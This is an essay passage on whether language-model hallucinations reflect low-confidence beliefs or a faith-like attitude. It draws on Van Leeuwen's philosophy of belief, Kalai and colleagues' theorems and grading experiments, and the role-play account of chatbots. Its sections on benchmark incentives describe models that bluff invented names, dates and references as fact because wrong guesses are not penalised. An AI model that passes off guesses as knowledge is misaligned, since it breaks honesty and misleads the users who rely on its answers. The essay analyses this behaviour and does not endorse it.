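# Whether hallucinated content in language models clusters on uncertain beliefs

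## The question and its two meanings of "uncertain belief"

Large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions correctly. They also state names, dates, quotations and references that do not exist, often in wording that gives the reader no warning. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, and most work on the subject deals with how often they occur and how to detect or prevent them. A further question, which belongs as much to the philosophy of mind as to engineering, is what state, if any, the invented detail comes from. A person who gives a wrong date may have misremembered it or may be telling a story, and the two cases differ in how the person goes on to use the date and what would make them withdraw it. It is unclear whether anything in a language model corresponds to that difference.

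Suppose a student asks a chatbot for research on how far foxes travel at night in cities. The chatbot recommends a 2014 article by Hartley and Osei, "Night-time ranging of foxes in three English cities", and gives a volume number and page range. The topic is real, the title resembles ones zoologists write, and the page range is a sensible length, but the article does not exist. What was the model's relation to this reference when it produced it?

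The model may have made an ordinary factual mistake, like a librarian who misremembers a title. Or it may have made the article up, somewhat like a preacher who adds details to a sacred story without checking them but isn't lying. It may also have only produced probable words, in which case "mistake" and "invention" describe only how the reader interprets them.

The comparison with the preacher has a precise form in philosophy. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) argued that the word "belief" covers two different attitudes, and that people invent freely within one but hardly at all within the other. No published work appears to apply this distinction to hallucination, so applying it requires drawing on related work in philosophy and machine learning that had other purposes.

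### How a model comes to state a reference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model therefore supplies P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token t given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token.

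The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then train it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have followed it with more questions.

Suppose the fox answer has got as far as "by Hartley and". To use illustrative numbers, "Osei" might have a probability of 0.04, "Jones" and "Marsh" 0.03 each, and hundreds of other surnames the remainder. The model samples one surname, say "Osei", then generates the year, volume and pages as it would for a paper by Hartley and Osei. It doesn't look the article up unless the developer has connected it to a search tool and it uses that tool. The model follows the same procedure to complete "The capital of France is", where "Paris" might have a probability of 0.98. The reader sees only the sampled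 token, not whether its probability was 0.04 or 0.98.

Confidence is a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. (Many philosophers call this a "credence", but Van Leeuwen uses that word for something else.) The probability a model gives a sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities, is a poor guide to the model's confidence in what the sentence means. Imagine a true sentence of eight tokens in which each token has a probability of 0.5, because at each point there are two equally good ways to continue. The probability of that exact sentence is 0.5 to the eighth power, or 1 in 256, even though the model may put nearly all its probability on sentences with the same meaning. Researchers have therefore asked models to state their confidence as a number, or repeated a question and measured how widely the answers spread over different meanings, a quantity called semantic entropy. These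 methods can give different results.

This report uses "hallucination" to mean a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or lacks support. The literature has no single definition. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instructions or with a document the user supplied. The fox article is a factuality hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines a factual hallucination as an answer that contradicts the set of true statements, and also includes unverifiable information that the model presents as fact. This addition is sensible because the model has no better grounds for stating an invented detail if nobody can check it, or even if it happens to be true.

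Researchers disagree most about whether a hesitant wrong answer counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. If a chatbot replies "I am not sure, but there may be a paper by Hartley", it has not presented the paper as fact, so it has not hallucinated under that definition. But Kim and colleagues use "confident" to mean only that the wording contains no hedge. The fox reference is confident in that sense even though the surname had a probability of 0.04. A good deal of confusion about hallucination comes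 from conflating unhedged wording with a high degree of certainty.

A confabulation is a hallucination whose content is arbitrary, so asking again tends to produce a different wrong answer. If the student repeats the question and the model now cites a 2011 article by Marsh and Bell instead, it has confabulated. If the model repeats a popular misconception word for word every time, that is a hallucination but not a confabulation.

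Kim and colleagues define confabulation differently. They repeat a question with different phrasings, instructions and random sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after a trick question about Moses. People asked how many animals of each kind he took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that Noah built it. If every version produces a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The stubborn misconception is a confabulation in their sense because it persists through every rephrasing, but that consistency also means it is not arbitrary. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which of the two meanings each paper uses.

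An invented specific is a particular name, date, number, title or quotation that a model states without any basis in its training data or prompt. This definition again excludes the misconception, which the model learned from countless web pages. It covers the fox article, assuming that no text in the training data mentions it. That is hard to verify for a real model, because the training data run to trillions of words and are rarely open to inspection. The comparison with religious elaboration still has to be tested on invented specifics, because the only thing to explain about a misconception is that the model copied somebody else's error.

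### Two attitudes under one word

Van Leeuwen compares "belief" to "jade". For centuries people took jade to be one stone, until chemistry showed that the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He thinks careful attention to how people use their "beliefs" shows that this word also covers more than one thing.

Van Leeuwen's argument depends on separating the content of a mental state, which is what it represents, from the attitude, which is the role that the representation plays for the person who has it. If Bob believes that coffee is acidic and Jennifer merely hypothesizes that it is, they have different attitudes with the same content. Sam, who believes that coffee is alkaline, shares Bob's attitude but not the content. Because the two vary independently, one cannot infer the attitude from the content. For example, someone who thinks that Mao's policies caused no famine may be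 a history student who misread a textbook and so holds a matter-of-fact belief that happens to be false. The same thought may play a quite different role for a committed Maoist. In *Response Overview*, a reply to three commentaries on his later book, Van Leeuwen writes more generally that the content of a mental state is "never a decisive indicator of its attitude type".

The fox article's mundane subject does not establish that the model's attitude to the article, if it has one, is the everyday kind. Nor does the article's falsehood count against the everyday kind. Van Leeuwen's theory does not require all factual beliefs to be true or all religious credences to be false, because truth concerns the relation between a content and the world.

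Factual belief is his term for everyday beliefs, such as those people have about what is in their kitchens. Like any belief, a factual belief combines with desires to produce action, and it has three other distinguishing features.

The first is independence of practical setting. A factual belief guides behaviour wherever its content is relevant, whereas imagining guides behaviour only within the game of make-believe. Van Leeuwen cites a 1996 experiment in which Golomb and Kuersten had adults play at picnics with children, using modelling dough for cookies. When an adult actually bit into the dough, the children were startled, because they still believed it was dough while they pretended it was a cookie.

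Factual beliefs also govern other attitudes, meaning that they supply the background information for inferences among those attitudes. If you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, you also imagine it sinking, because you believe that it is marble and that marble sinks. Other attitudes do not govern factual beliefs in this way, so imagining the scene does not lead you to believe that the statue is at the bottom of the sea.

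The remaining mark of a factual belief is vulnerability to evidence. People tend to lose a factual belief involuntarily when it conflicts with perception, when they see that it leads to a contradiction, or when it fails to cohere with other beliefs that are themselves vulnerable in this way. For example, a traveller who thinks that Germany still uses the Deutschmark loses that belief on seeing euros. This involuntariness distinguishes factual beliefs from hypotheses, which people can choose whether to revise in light of evidence.

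Van Leeuwen collects findings suggesting that many religious attitudes lack all three marks. Astuti and Harris found that Vezo villagers in Madagascar were more likely to credit the dead with thoughts and perceptions after hearing a story about ritual than after hearing a plain description of a corpse, so the attitude seems to depend on setting. Barrett and Keil gave people from several religions stories in which God helps more than one person. Their subjects said that God is everywhere at once but tended to remember him as helping one person and then the next, so they were not using the doctrine they professed as background for their inferences. A doomsday sect often becomes more committed despite the evidence of a failed prophecy, whereas the belief that computers would break down on 1 January 2000 vanished when they did not.

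He calls the attitude behind such cases religious credence. It has nothing to do with low confidence. It is closer to the imagining that drives pretend play, except that people take it with full seriousness. Its own marks are these:

- *Perceived normative orientation.* People take the actions that a credence guides to be virtuous because the credence guides them.
- *Free elaboration.* People build on their credences imaginatively and so arrive at new credences.
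- *Vulnerability to special authority.* A credence tends to give way when the person notices that it contradicts the word of a revered figure, and such figures are also a source of new ones. The authority in question differs from expertise. A congregation may dismiss a pastor for adultery, but a firm is unlikely to dismiss its computer consultant for it.

The term covers more than its name suggests. Van Leeuwen (2026), in *Religion as Make-Believe*, a short piece about his book of that name, applies the idea to political disputes such as the one over climate change, in which a claim that should depend on evidence becomes a marker of identity. Not everyone accepts the theory. For example, *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) argues that in many of his cases the unusual content explains the unusual behaviour, so there is no need to posit a second attitude.

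The question for a language model is whether it has credence-like attitudes, meaning attitudes with the functional marks of religious credence, whatever their subject matter. Van Leeuwen's theory leaves room for this. He describes factual belief and religious credence as "attractor" positions in a space with several dimensions, around which actual attitudes cluster, and he expects mixed cases and stragglers. He also says that anyone who classifies another kind of "belief" this way should give evidence of which marks of factual belief it lacks, and then a theory of the marks that are special to it. Of the marks of religious credence, hallucination most obviously resembles free elaboration.

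### Free elaboration and the competence clause

In 1741 the New England preacher Jonathan Edwards told a congregation that God was angrier with many living people, doubtless including some of those listening, than with many already in hell. The Bible neither states nor implies this. The claim fits reasonably well with what the Bible says about God's anger, and Edwards was entirely serious about it, but he or someone he got it from added the comparison. Van Leeuwen compares this with his own belief that there are raw almonds in his cupboard. That belief neither implies nor rules out that there are cashews there too. He can imagine the cashews, but his belief about the almonds does not lead him to believe in them.

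He uses such cases to define free elaboration. A class of attitudes is open to free elaboration if and only if people who have attitudes in that class build on them imaginatively, and thereby generate more attitudes of the same class, in ways that no pattern of rational inference, such as induction or deduction, can support.

Free elaboration describes a class of attitudes, so no single output from a language model can exhibit it, however fanciful the output is. To apply the term to a model, one would need to know how the model's states of that class generally arise.

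The new item must also belong to the *same class* as the items from which it grew. When Van Leeuwen imagines cashews, he starts from a belief and ends with an imagining, which does not make his beliefs open to free elaboration. For the fox article to be a free elaboration, it would have to belong to the same class as whatever the model built it from, presumably its correct information about foxes, zoologists and journals. If it does, and if that information has the marks of factual belief, then the article looks like a defective factual belief. The elaboration view therefore requires one of two larger claims. Either all the states the model draws on when it answers such questions are credence-like, including the correct ones, or the model draws on two classes of state and the invented article grew from the credence-like one.

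Finally, "free" means free of rational support, and what is invented can still be constrained. Van Leeuwen notes that limits of memory shape what people invent, and that new credences usually cohere with old ones. The fox article is similarly constrained, since every part of it is plausible. A model also generalizes from patterns in its data, which is a form of induction, and this may well support the claim that somebody has published on the movements of urban foxes. But the student asked for a title, and induction gives no support to the claim that Hartley and Osei published under that title in 2014.

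Van Leeuwen himself observes that imagining also satisfies the definition. A system that elaborated freely might therefore only be telling stories. Showing that its attitude was closer to faith than to fiction would require one of the other marks of religious credence.

Van Leeuwen holds that factual belief has a conservative ontology, meaning that what it posits follows by rational inference from perception or from other factual beliefs. He adds a qualification that is the hardest part of the theory to apply. The claim holds only "as a matter of competence", which sets aside performance errors such as false memory. Competence is what a capacity does when it works as it should, and a performance error is a slip in its working. The theory needs this qualification because otherwise every false memory would make the person who has it a free elaborator. For example, someone may clearly remember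 buying cashews last week when they actually bought them last year, and so believe there are still some in the cupboard. The belief is false and comes from a memory error, but it is still a factual belief, and the person will give it up on opening the cupboard and finding no cashews.

With the clause in place, an unsupported invention may be either free elaboration or a factual belief produced by a performance error. We can usually draw this distinction for human beings because we have independent ideas about what memory is for and how it behaves when it works properly. For a language model, there are at least two candidate standards. If the model's competence is to continue text plausibly, which is what the first stage of training rewards, then the fox article shows that competence working properly, since it is an excellent continuation. If its competence is to answer questions truthfully,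 which is one aim of the later stages, then the same article is a performance error. People who regard hallucinations as mistakes and people who regard them as elaborations can therefore disagree about which standard applies, even if they agree on every word the model printed and the probabilities behind each word.

How often a model hallucinates does not by itself settle whether hallucination is a slip, even if it happens whenever the model lacks the information. Some human memory failures are regular too, and the competence clause sets no rate above which errors stop being errors. A sceptic can add that both candidate standards belong to the developers, who chose the training objectives, and that the model has no competence of its own to violate. The view that the model takes no attitude to what it writes starts from this claim.

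### Low confidence and a different attitude

"Uncertain belief" can mean a belief held with low confidence, or an attitude that is not quite belief in the everyday sense because it resembles religious credence more than factual belief. Whether hallucinations cluster on uncertain beliefs is therefore two questions. Experiments can test fairly directly whether models hallucinate where their confidence is low, but no instrument exists for testing whether they hallucinate where their attitude is credence-like.

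A hesitant factual belief is still a factual belief. Someone who is 60% sure that the chemist's is open will try the door and give up the belief at once if it is locked. The two meanings are easy to confuse because people who talk about their faith often sound unsure too.

Van Leeuwen (2022), in *Two Concepts of Belief Strength*, distinguishes two things people may mean when they call a belief strong. Epistemic confidence is how much a belief feels like knowledge to the person who holds it. Identity centrality is how much that person experiences it as part of who they are socially. His example is an imaginary young Afrikaner, Johan, who tells everyone he meets that his late father opposed apartheid. The claim is central to Johan's identity, but he privately suspects that his father made it up. Johan is also certain that Istanbul used to be called Constantinople, which doesn't matter to him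 at all. So either confidence or centrality can be high while the other is low. According to the ethnographies Van Leeuwen relies on, real believers sometimes doubt beliefs that are central to their identity, as Johan does. Members of the Vineyard, an American evangelical church, joke about whether a feeling came from God or from lunch, and they keep attending.

He describes a problem with several questionnaires in the psychology of religion, which ask people to mark how strongly they agree with a doctrine on a scale from, say, −3 to +3. A person who is sure that the doctrine is true will mark +3, and so will a person whose identity depends on it. Because both give the same mark, no statistical refinement can separate them. Identity centrality is not the same as religious credence, and his epistemic confidence is something a person feels, which we cannot assume of a language model. Still,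 a measure of a model's confidence may also take the same value under two different attitudes.

Four examples fill the possible combinations.

| | Factual belief, or an error in it | Elaboration or fiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Low confidence** | A guessed birthday: asked when a little-known chemist was born, the model gives 14 March, and the next time 2 November | An improvised story detail: asked for a tale about a lighthouse keeper, the model names him Tobias, and the next time Edwin |
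| **High confidence** | A common misconception: the model repeats that people use only a tenth of their brains | Sherlock Holmes's address: the model gives 221B Baker Street every time |

The columns sort the examples by how we would ordinarily regard a person who gave these answers. The three views differ on whether the columns apply to a model at all.

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a counterpart to this misconception in models. It scores how strongly a model holds each false answer and calls those above a threshold "delusions". The score treats belief as a degree of confidence, so a delusion here is a high-confidence factual error and does not imply a religious or otherwise special attitude. Such errors show that a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

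A person can factually believe that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in Conan Doyle's stories, because that is a fact about the books. The address belongs under fiction only when the speaker is playing along, like a guide who points at a window and tells tourists that Holmes used to sit there. The speaker might use the same sentence in both cases, with equally high confidence.

In the low-confidence row, "confidence" means slightly different things for the two examples. The chemist was born on a particular day, so a probability spread over many dates reflects a missing fact. The lighthouse keeper has no true name, so low confidence in "Tobias" can only mean that many other names would have done as well. In both cases, however, the model draws at random from a flat distribution, and the answer changes when somebody asks again. A method that measures only the spread of the answers will therefore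 give the guessed birthday and the keeper's name the same score.

The surname "Osei", with a probability of 0.04, came from a similarly flat distribution. It might have been a poor guess at the author of a real article, as the birthday was a guess at a real date, or it might have been an addition like "Tobias". An experiment showing that every invented reference comes from such a distribution would answer the question about confidence but not the question about attitude, because both accounts predict that result.

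## The case that hallucinations are errors about ordinary facts

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the birthday of one of them, the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave the dates 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

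*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares hallucinated answers to those of students who guess, and sometimes bluff, when they are unsure on a hard exam. On this view, an invented detail is a failed attempt to state an ordinary fact. The question has a right answer, the model lacks it, and something in the model's training makes it answer anyway. The paper argues that the first stage of training, on a large body of text, makes some of these errors unavoidable, and that later stages fail to remove them because developers use tests that reward guessing.

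### From generating text to classifying it

A model trained only on true statements could avoid producing false ones by repeating its training data or by answering "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues show why a model that has learned its task well will usually do neither. They compare generating text with the easier task of telling valid text from invalid, and prove that a model that would do badly at the easier task must also do badly at generating text.

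The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training data come from a probability distribution, p, that gives the errors zero probability. The trained model is a second distribution, p̂, over the same texts. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

The easier task works as follows. Half the time the examiner presents a text from p, which is therefore valid. The other half of the time the examiner picks one of the errors, each with the same chance. The classifier has to say which kind of text it has seen. Any language model can serve as this classifier: take the probability that the model gives the text, and answer "valid" if it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" if it is not. Call the share of wrong verdicts err_iiv, for "is it valid". The theorem then states:

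err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model assigns to all the texts it rates above the threshold and the total that p assigns to the same texts.

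The proof considers the classifier's two possible mistakes. The first is to accept an error. The examiner presents any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates an accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, so each of these mistakes counts at least twice as much in generation. The second is to reject a valid text. Suppose that valid texts below the threshold make up a fifth of p. A calibrated model must then generate texts below the threshold about a fifth of the time. Most of these texts must be errors, because at most |V| valid texts fall below the threshold and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|.

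Suppose there are 100 people, each with one true birthday statement and 364 false ones, so |V| is 100 and |E| is 36,400. All the true statements are equally common in p. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays and gives each of those statements the correct probability of 0.01. For the other 20 people it has learned only names, so it spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over their 7,300 possible statements, giving each a probability of 1/36,500. This is just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 make up a tenth of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. Since δ is zero here, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 0.197. The actual rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or just over 0.199.

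This model could avoid every error by putting all its probability on the 80 birthdays it has learned. It would then give a total probability of 1 to texts that have only 0.80 in p, so δ would be 0.20 and the bound would fall below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model that never errs if it is badly calibrated. Standard first-stage training works against such miscalibration. It minimizes a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, and δ equals the slope of this loss when one scales the probabilities of all the highly rated texts up or down together. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training tends to push δ toward zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first stage of training. For example, a program that looks answers up in a fixed table and otherwise replies "I don't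 know" never hallucinates.

The theorem assumes error-free training data, which is a concession to the other side, since false statements in the data would presumably add errors. It also assumes that every text is either valid or an error, so a long biography with one wrong date counts as an error. It assumes nothing about neural networks or next-token prediction.

This generality is a strength in a theorem about error rates, but it limits what we can learn from the theorem about attitudes. The proof does not depend on why a text counts as valid. *Innovation* (2026) makes a similar observation about an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. If the model were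 trained on the lives of the saints instead, adding an unrecorded miracle would count as an error, and the same bound would apply. Since the theorem does not distinguish a mistake about a birthday from an embellishment of a legend, the claim that hallucinations concern ordinary facts has to rest on the examples.

### Facts that appear only once

The classifier does well where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but badly on facts such as birthdays, because knowing a thousand birthdays does not help with the next. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be asked about such facts without having seen them. They use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates the chance of encountering something new from the share of observations that have occurred only once. For example, if a naturalist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only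 once, the next butterfly has roughly a one in five chance of belonging to a species the naturalist has not yet caught.

The same goes for birthdays. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then the chance that a new birthday statement from the same source concerns someone whose birthday does not appear at all is also about a fifth. The model's errors come from these missing birthdays, even though it may have perfectly memorized the ones that appear once.

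The formal result covers "arbitrary facts". Each question c has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers independently of every other question, and "I don't know" is always valid too. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on these data satisfies

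err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday, and "min" takes the smallest such number over all questions.

Suppose N is 100 million and 20 million of the examples are singletons, so that sr is 0.20. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate of at least 0.18. In their informal description of the result, Kalai and colleagues drop these small terms and say that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The terms matter more when there are fewer examples. With a million examples and the same sr, the third term is 0.118 and the lower bound is below 0.08. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve a rate of about sr, so the best achievable rate in the larger case is close to 20%.

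The singleton rate is a share of examples. If the data mention Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the rate is two in ten, even though two of the three people are singletons. Models seldom get famous people's birthdays wrong because the data repeat them many times.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on models small enough to train by the thousand. They used facts about films, each made up of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each fact recurred in the training data. As the share of facts seen once went from 0 to 100%, the rate of false output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This fits the theory, because its lower bound on hallucination subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then made some models deliberately overconfident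 by repeating a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, and hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy. A leading journal published the result in February 2026, but it lists the reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, initials and institutions that match those of Kalai and Vempala.

The account is weakest on references. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so references should seldom be singletons. Yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper. They reply that a low singleton rate only makes the lower bound low, and that the model may also store this kind of fact poorly, less reliably than a database of titles would. Their example of a poor model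 is an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because the last two words are the same. It must get at least half of these cases wrong, however much text it is trained on.

If a model stores titles poorly, its mistakes about them are still errors about ordinary facts, so the reply is consistent with the error view. But the reply is much less exact than the birthday argument. Nobody has calculated how many invented references to expect from a given model, so the theory can account for the fox article but did not predict it.

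### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to how models are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of getting the point if it names a day at random, and no chance if it abstains. Under this scheme, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave a little, but under its grading instructions an abstention might still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

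In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini, a later model, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

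They propose to tell the model, within the question, what a mistake costs. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A model with confidence c in its answer then expects to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the figure as 2, a slip that the later version corrects.) At a confidence of 0.6 the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 0.9 it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. Setting t to zero brings back the usual scheme, under which guessing costs nothing.

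Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the original work as "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version adds an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If the model judged that they disagreed, the researchers replaced the answer with "I don't know". This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy, in Gemini's case from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who cares about the leaderboard would not adopt the method. When the question included a statement that a wrong answer would lose one point, the same method improved all four models' scores, raising Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55.

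The experiment shows which method a developer would choose under each scoring rule. It does not show that models *trained* under the new rule would hallucinate less, which the paper's explanation of why hallucinations persist requires. Three of the four authors work or used to work for OpenAI, and it is fairly convenient for a developer to place much of the blame on the field's shared benchmarks. This is no argument against the proofs, but the claim about incentives does not rest on proofs alone.

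Much of the published criticism has been practical. InfoQ (2025), a technology news site, quotes a commenter who pointed out that the improved OpenAI model would answer "I don't know" to more than half the questions, and who thought that "Nobody would use something that did that". The *Nature* figures support the first point, since GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of SimpleQA unanswered. However, SimpleQA is full of obscure questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico, so everyday users would presumably see fewer refusals. If the commenter is right about what users want, that also supports the diagnosis, because customers would then be rewarding guesses just as the benchmarks do.

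### Guessing and believing

On the error view, hallucinations seem to be performance errors under Van Leeuwen's competence clause. A model that names the wrong birthday would then have a mistaken factual belief, like someone who falsely remembers buying cashews.

But the comparison with an exam does not support this. A student who has forgotten a date and writes "30 September" because a blank scores nothing has not misremembered it. The student's memory correctly produces no date, and guessing is the best move under the rules, so no capacity has slipped. Nor does the student *believe* that the event took place on 30 September. The competence clause excuses defective beliefs, and a guess that someone knows to be a guess is not a belief. Van Leeuwen had in mind false memories, not exam guesses, even though both can produce the same wrong date.

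The theorem raises a similar difficulty. In the example of the 100 birthdays, the model made false statements *because* it was well calibrated, which is what the first stage of training is meant to produce. Those statements are therefore errors only if the model is judged by whether it answers truthfully. Kalai and colleagues plainly prefer that standard, but their preference is a judgement about what developers ought to want, which no theorem about error rates could establish.

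The error view therefore combines two claims. The first is that an invented detail is a false answer to an ordinary factual question. The evidence for this is good for birthdays and fair for references. The second is that the state behind the answer is a factual belief. This needs a separate argument, which Kalai's definition of hallucination does not supply. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on one of his lectures, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs, which leaves open what state produced it.

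By Van Leeuwen's criteria, a date that a student knowingly guesses in an exam is far from a factual belief. The guess affects what the student writes in the exam and nothing outside it. The student would not put the date in a letter to a historian, or use it to work out how old somebody was at the time. A student who later learns the true date has no belief to give up. The guess is closer to a hypothesis than to religious credence, because the student sees no virtue in acting on it and no revered authority supports it.

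Kalai and colleagues separate the guess from the belief in their mathematics, although they draw no conclusion from the distinction. In their proof that guessing is optimal, they represent the test-taker's beliefs as a probability distribution over which answers are correct, and the test-taker chooses an answer based on that distribution. A model that puts about 1/365 on every date believes, at most, that the birthday could be any day of the year, which is a sensible belief. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which fits this kind of belief better than a false memory, since a false memory would normally have produced the same date each time.

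This suggests a weaker and more defensible form of the error view, in which the invented detail is a guess that the model's information about the world supports only weakly. That would be enough to resist the comparison with religious elaboration, at least for simple answers, because free elaboration stays within one kind of attitude, while someone who goes from beliefs to a guess moves to a different kind. A defender of the error view can then leave open whether models have factual beliefs at all.

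The weaker form does need the model to be guessing in something like the student's sense. Scott Alexander argues in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a hallucinating model gives its best guess while knowing that the guess is very probably wrong. As evidence he cites findings that features associated with deception are active inside a model while it hallucinates. A reader replied in the comments that brain scans can also distinguish true from false recollections in people who endorse both equally, so an internal difference may exist without the person, or the model, being able to notice it. This objection is logically sound, and it applies to any argument that infers directly from a measurable difference that the model knows it is guessing.

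Behaviour under different scoring rules is better evidence, because changing the rules should affect how often a model guesses but not what it believes. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions again, this time telling it to make its best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. The share it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its original answers stayed the same, only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right. The additional answers look very much like guesses, which the model could have given the first time but did not.

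The wrong answers that models still give under a penalty look less like guesses. The four models in the main experiment mostly abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but when it was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than refusing every question. Someone who knew they were guessing and understood the rule would have abstained. Perhaps the models were overconfident in many of their wrong answers, as a person with a false memory is, or perhaps they followed the instruction badly. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do suggest that "guess" may describe some hallucinations and "mistaken belief" others, even within one model and one set of questions.

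One example in Alexander's essay does not fit the comparison well. He imagines a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin and has to write an essay on it, with sources. The student writes that Thomas Edison invented it in 1910, that it made gin cheaper, and that the historian John Smith, in a seminal book, blamed the resulting drunkenness for Prohibition. "Edison" is a guess, because the gin had an inventor and, as far as the student knows, it could have been Edison. John Smith's book is harder to call a guess. One could say the student is guessing at the title of a real book, with a minute chance of being right, but the student has also given the book an argument and made it fit the rest of the story. The fox article, with its plausible title and its volume and page numbers, is more like the book than like the guess of Edison.

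## The case that hallucinations are free elaboration

The student made up John Smith's book on the cotton gin because the essay needed a source, not to answer a question the teacher had set. Novelists make up books for their characters' shelves in much the same way. If language models produce references this way, there is no underlying fact that the model got wrong. The names "Hartley and Osei" would only have to suit the rest of the reference, as "Tobias" only has to suit a fictional lighthouse keeper, and would not be a guess at the names of two real zoologists.

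### Improvising a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a developer turns a base model into a chatbot by placing text before the user's first message. The text describes a helpful, knowledgeable assistant and includes some sample conversation, laid out like a play. The model then continues the script plausibly, as it would any other text. When someone in the script has just asked the assistant a question, the most plausible continuation is the kind of answer a well-informed assistant would give. The model can draw on many characters for this, since its training data include novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews.

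They liken the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because it does not settle on a character in advance. Their best illustration is the game of Twenty Questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. The chatbot picks nothing. It answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. (A chatbot that writes itself hidden notes could record an object there, as they point out.)

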